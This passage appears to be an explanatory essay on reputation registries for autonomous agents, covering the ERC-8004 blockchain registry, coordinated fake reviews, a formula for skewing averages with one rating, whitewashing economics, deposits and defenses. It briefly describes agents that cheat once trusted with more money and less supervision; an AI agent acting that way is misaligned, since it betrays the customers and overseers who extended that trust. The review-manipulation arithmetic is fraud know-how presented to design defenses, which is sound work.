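The registry follows a standard called ERC-8004 and runs on blockchains, public ledgers that many computers maintain together. Anyone can register an agent, and anyone except its owner or authorized operators can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review on three blockchains from the launch on January 29, 2026, to May 13, a total of 173,473 agents and about 155,000 reviews. Most of the agents were placeholders. Only 3 percent of agents on Ethereum, 4 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 percent on Base had a valid description file that listed at least one service.

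The ban on rating one's own agent is easy to evade because it applies to an address, not a person. An owner can open a second wallet, which is an account on the blockchain, and post the review from there. But the new wallet needs a little money for the transaction fee, and that transfer can be traced. Xiong and colleagues looked up who had first sent money to each reviewer's wallet. When several wallets led back to the same source, they flagged the reviewers as coordinated. They then removed the flagged reviews to see what remained.

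| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no valid feedback | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

A shared source of money does not prove that one person controls the wallets. Two strangers may have bought their first coins from the same exchange, or a company may have set up wallets for its customers, so the flagged shares could include some independent reviewers. But the reviewers' behavior supports the suspicion. In the largest groups, they worked through long lists of agents and reused the same few scores and labels. On BNB Smart Chain, the average reviewer had posted 387 reviews in about three months.

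Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, flagged reviews raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so not all of them were self-praise. Some of the groups may have been trying to make a new market look busy.

One review can be enough to ruin a score, because the registry's built-in summary is a plain average and a rating can be almost any number. To move an agent with *n* reviews and an average of *m* to a target *t*, an attacker posts a single rating of

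rating = (*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would bring its average down to zero.

Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 would stop this particular attack, but an attacker could still post several perfect ratings. The number needed to reach the target is

number of ratings = *n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

An agent with ten reviews averaging 80 needs ten perfect ratings to raise its average to 90, which would cost about three cents on Base. The median agent needed only one perfect rating, since most agents had very few reviews. Using the median rating instead of the average would make a single extreme review harmless, but it would not help when most reviews are fake.

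The standard's designers warn against averaging everyone's reviews, and expect users to choose which reviewers to trust or to rely on services that rate the reviewers. By May, Xiong and colleagues had found no such ratings. They also found that at least 98.7 percent of the reviews on each blockchain included no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. On Base, only about 6 percent of the reviewers had made any payment of the type that agents there usually accept.

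Cheaters also had little to gain. Among the agents on Base whose income the researchers could trace, the median had received about 70 cents. That is 259 times the cost of a review, so a fake review could easily pay for itself, but such a small sum would hardly attract a professional criminal. The study therefore shows how people behaved in a new and nearly empty market. If agents start handling large sums there, more capable attackers will probably come, but operators will also have more reason to pay for defenses.

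These percentages would not carry over to a registry like Experian's, which can decide whose reports to accept. But such a registry could still face a similar attack, because the owner of a bad agent could open an online shop and report excellent behavior by that agent. A registry should check the shops that supply its data as carefully as the agents it scores, and it should not let one small shop determine an agent's score.

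### What a new identity costs

An operator can also escape a bad score by whitewashing, which means registering again under a new name. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied communities where new names are free. Such a community can't treat an offender worse than a newcomer, because the offender would come back as a newcomer. To deter offenses, it has to treat every newcomer with suspicion, including the honest ones. They compared this to paying dues and found that no other arrangement does much better while names remain free.

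A simple case shows how the cost of starting again affects the temptation to cheat. Suppose an honest agent earns $10 in each period, and its operator values money that arrives one period later at 95 percent of its face value. All the agent's future earnings are then worth

10 / (1 − 0.95) = $200

If the agent cheats, it takes a single sum and abandons its name. It earns nothing for *T* periods while it builds a new reputation, and then earns $10 a period again. At the moment it cheats, those later earnings are worth 200 × 0.95^*T*. Cheating therefore pays if

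gain from cheating > 200 × (1 − 0.95^*T*) + cost of a new identity

If the agent can rebuild its reputation in 4 periods, cheating is profitable when it gains more than about $37 plus the cost of the new identity. If rebuilding takes 40 periods, the gain has to exceed about $174 plus that cost. An agent that could steal $150 and register again for free would cheat in the first case but not in the second.

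Honest newcomers also have to sit through the longer wait. On the day a new agent registers, its future earnings are worth about $163 if it has to wait 4 periods, but only about $26 if it has to wait 40. A programmer who would have to spend $50 to build an agent would not build it if the wait were 40 periods. The longer wait would keep out most of the thieves, but also honest programmers for whom it makes an agent unprofitable.

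The calculation also assumes that the agent starts rebuilding only after it has cheated. An operator that prepares a spare identity in advance loses no time. If it can also give the spare fake reviews for a fraction of a cent each, cheating is profitable for almost any sum. Sybil identities (many identities that one party controls but presents as independent) therefore make whitewashing much more effective. A waiting period is useful only if the registry can stop an operator from waiting under several names at once.

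### When a better reputation increases the temptation

In the simple case, the agent earns the same $10 however good its reputation is. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) uses a more realistic model, in which a better reputation brings more business. The agent then has more to lose by cheating, but it could also steal more, because customers entrust it with more money.

When reputations change slowly and there is no deposit, which effect is stronger depends on whether the future fees on each dollar the agent handles are worth more than the one-time gain from cheating. In the simulations, an honest agent keeps a fee of 6 cents per dollar in each period, while a cheat takes 70 cents once. If the operator values a dollar next period at 90 cents today, a fee of 6 cents forever is worth 60 cents. That is less than 70 cents, so the temptation to cheat grows as the agent's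 reputation improves. If the operator is more patient and values a dollar next period at 95 cents, the fees are worth $1.20, and a better reputation makes cheating less attractive.

This may help explain bust-outs, since an impatient borrower is most tempted to run when lenders trust her most. It also suggests a problem with giving high-scoring agents more authority and less supervision, because the score describes how they behaved when they had less to steal. Gatta and colleagues did not use data on real agents, however, so their model shows when this could happen but not how often it does.

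They also compared making a cheating agent start again with letting it keep its name and a somewhat damaged record. Cheating was generally worthwhile in fewer situations when the agent had to start again, so a registry would be making a mistake if it let years of good conduct outweigh a recent theft.

### Deposits as a deterrent

A deposit increases what an agent loses by cheating. In the simple case with a 4-period wait, an agent that could steal $150 would lose only about $37 of future earnings by doing so. A deposit of $113 seems to make up the difference.

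It is not quite enough, because money held in a deposit can't earn anything elsewhere. This makes honest work less profitable, so the agent has less to lose by abandoning its business. If the operator could have earned 1 percent a period on the money, the deposit has to be about $117, which costs the honest agent $1.17 of its $10 each period. At 5 percent, the deposit has to be about $139 and costs nearly $7 of the $10.

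Gatta and colleagues found that when money is expensive to tie up, a larger deposit can make cheating more tempting for an agent that handles a lot of business. In the case they could solve exactly, a larger deposit never made cheating worthwhile where a smaller one had prevented it. But larger deposits gave honest agents less reason to invest in the quality of their work. Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on deposits, which would reduce both problems. A registry could do this fairly easily by keeping the money in an ordinary savings account and passing on the interest.

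### Who pays for the defenses

Deposits are one of four main defenses, and each of them places some burden on honest operators or their customers.

| Defense | What it makes harder | Cost to an honest newcomer | Cost to privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposit | Cheating once and leaving | Money that it can't use | Small |
| Verified operator | Returning under a new name, or using many names | Documents, fees and delay | The registry learns who is behind each agent |
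| Limits on new agents | Cashing in a short record | A slow start | Small at one shop, larger if shops share totals |
| Reviews tied to payments | Posting reviews without being a customer | Few reviews at first | Reviews reveal who bought what |

Verifying operators helps most, because it lets a registry apply its limits, deposits and bans to the party that controls the agents. But people can fool identity checks, as they have with synthetic identities, and honest people will lend their good names for a fee, as they have with rented credit histories. One person can also register several companies, so the registry would have to find out who owns them. A small operator may find ownership harder to document than a large one with a legal department.

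Operators can be verified without revealing their names to every shop, or even to the registry. Friedman and Resnick proposed giving each person a single identifier for each community. A trusted issuer would check who the person was, then sign the identifier without seeing it, using a cryptographic blind signature. Shops could then be sure that the operator had only one identity. But someone who ruined that identity when young could never replace it, so the registry would have to let old marks expire.

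Xiong and colleagues recommend tying each review to a payment or another interaction that anyone can verify. This would have excluded nearly all the reviews they studied. But an owner could still pay his own agent from a second wallet and get the money back, less a small fee. So they also recommend limiting the influence of each person or group of related wallets, and either making reviewers risk a deposit or giving more weight to those who have spent more. Weighting by spending would favor large customers. These measures could also expose what people buy, since payments on these blockchains are public. A registry could instead check the receipts privately and publish only the score.

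The simple case also suggests how high a new agent's spending limit can be. If an agent can rebuild its reputation in 4 periods, it gains nothing by stealing less than about $37. A shop could therefore ask an unverified agent for a deposit or a verified operator only when a purchase exceeds that amount. Most honest newcomers could then start work immediately.

But an agent can visit a hundred shops at once. If each of them trusted it with $37, it could steal $3,700 before any of them reported it. The limit has to apply to the agent's total across all the shops, so someone has to keep a running record of how much it spends and where. If the agent works for only one customer, that record also shows where she shops and how much she spends.
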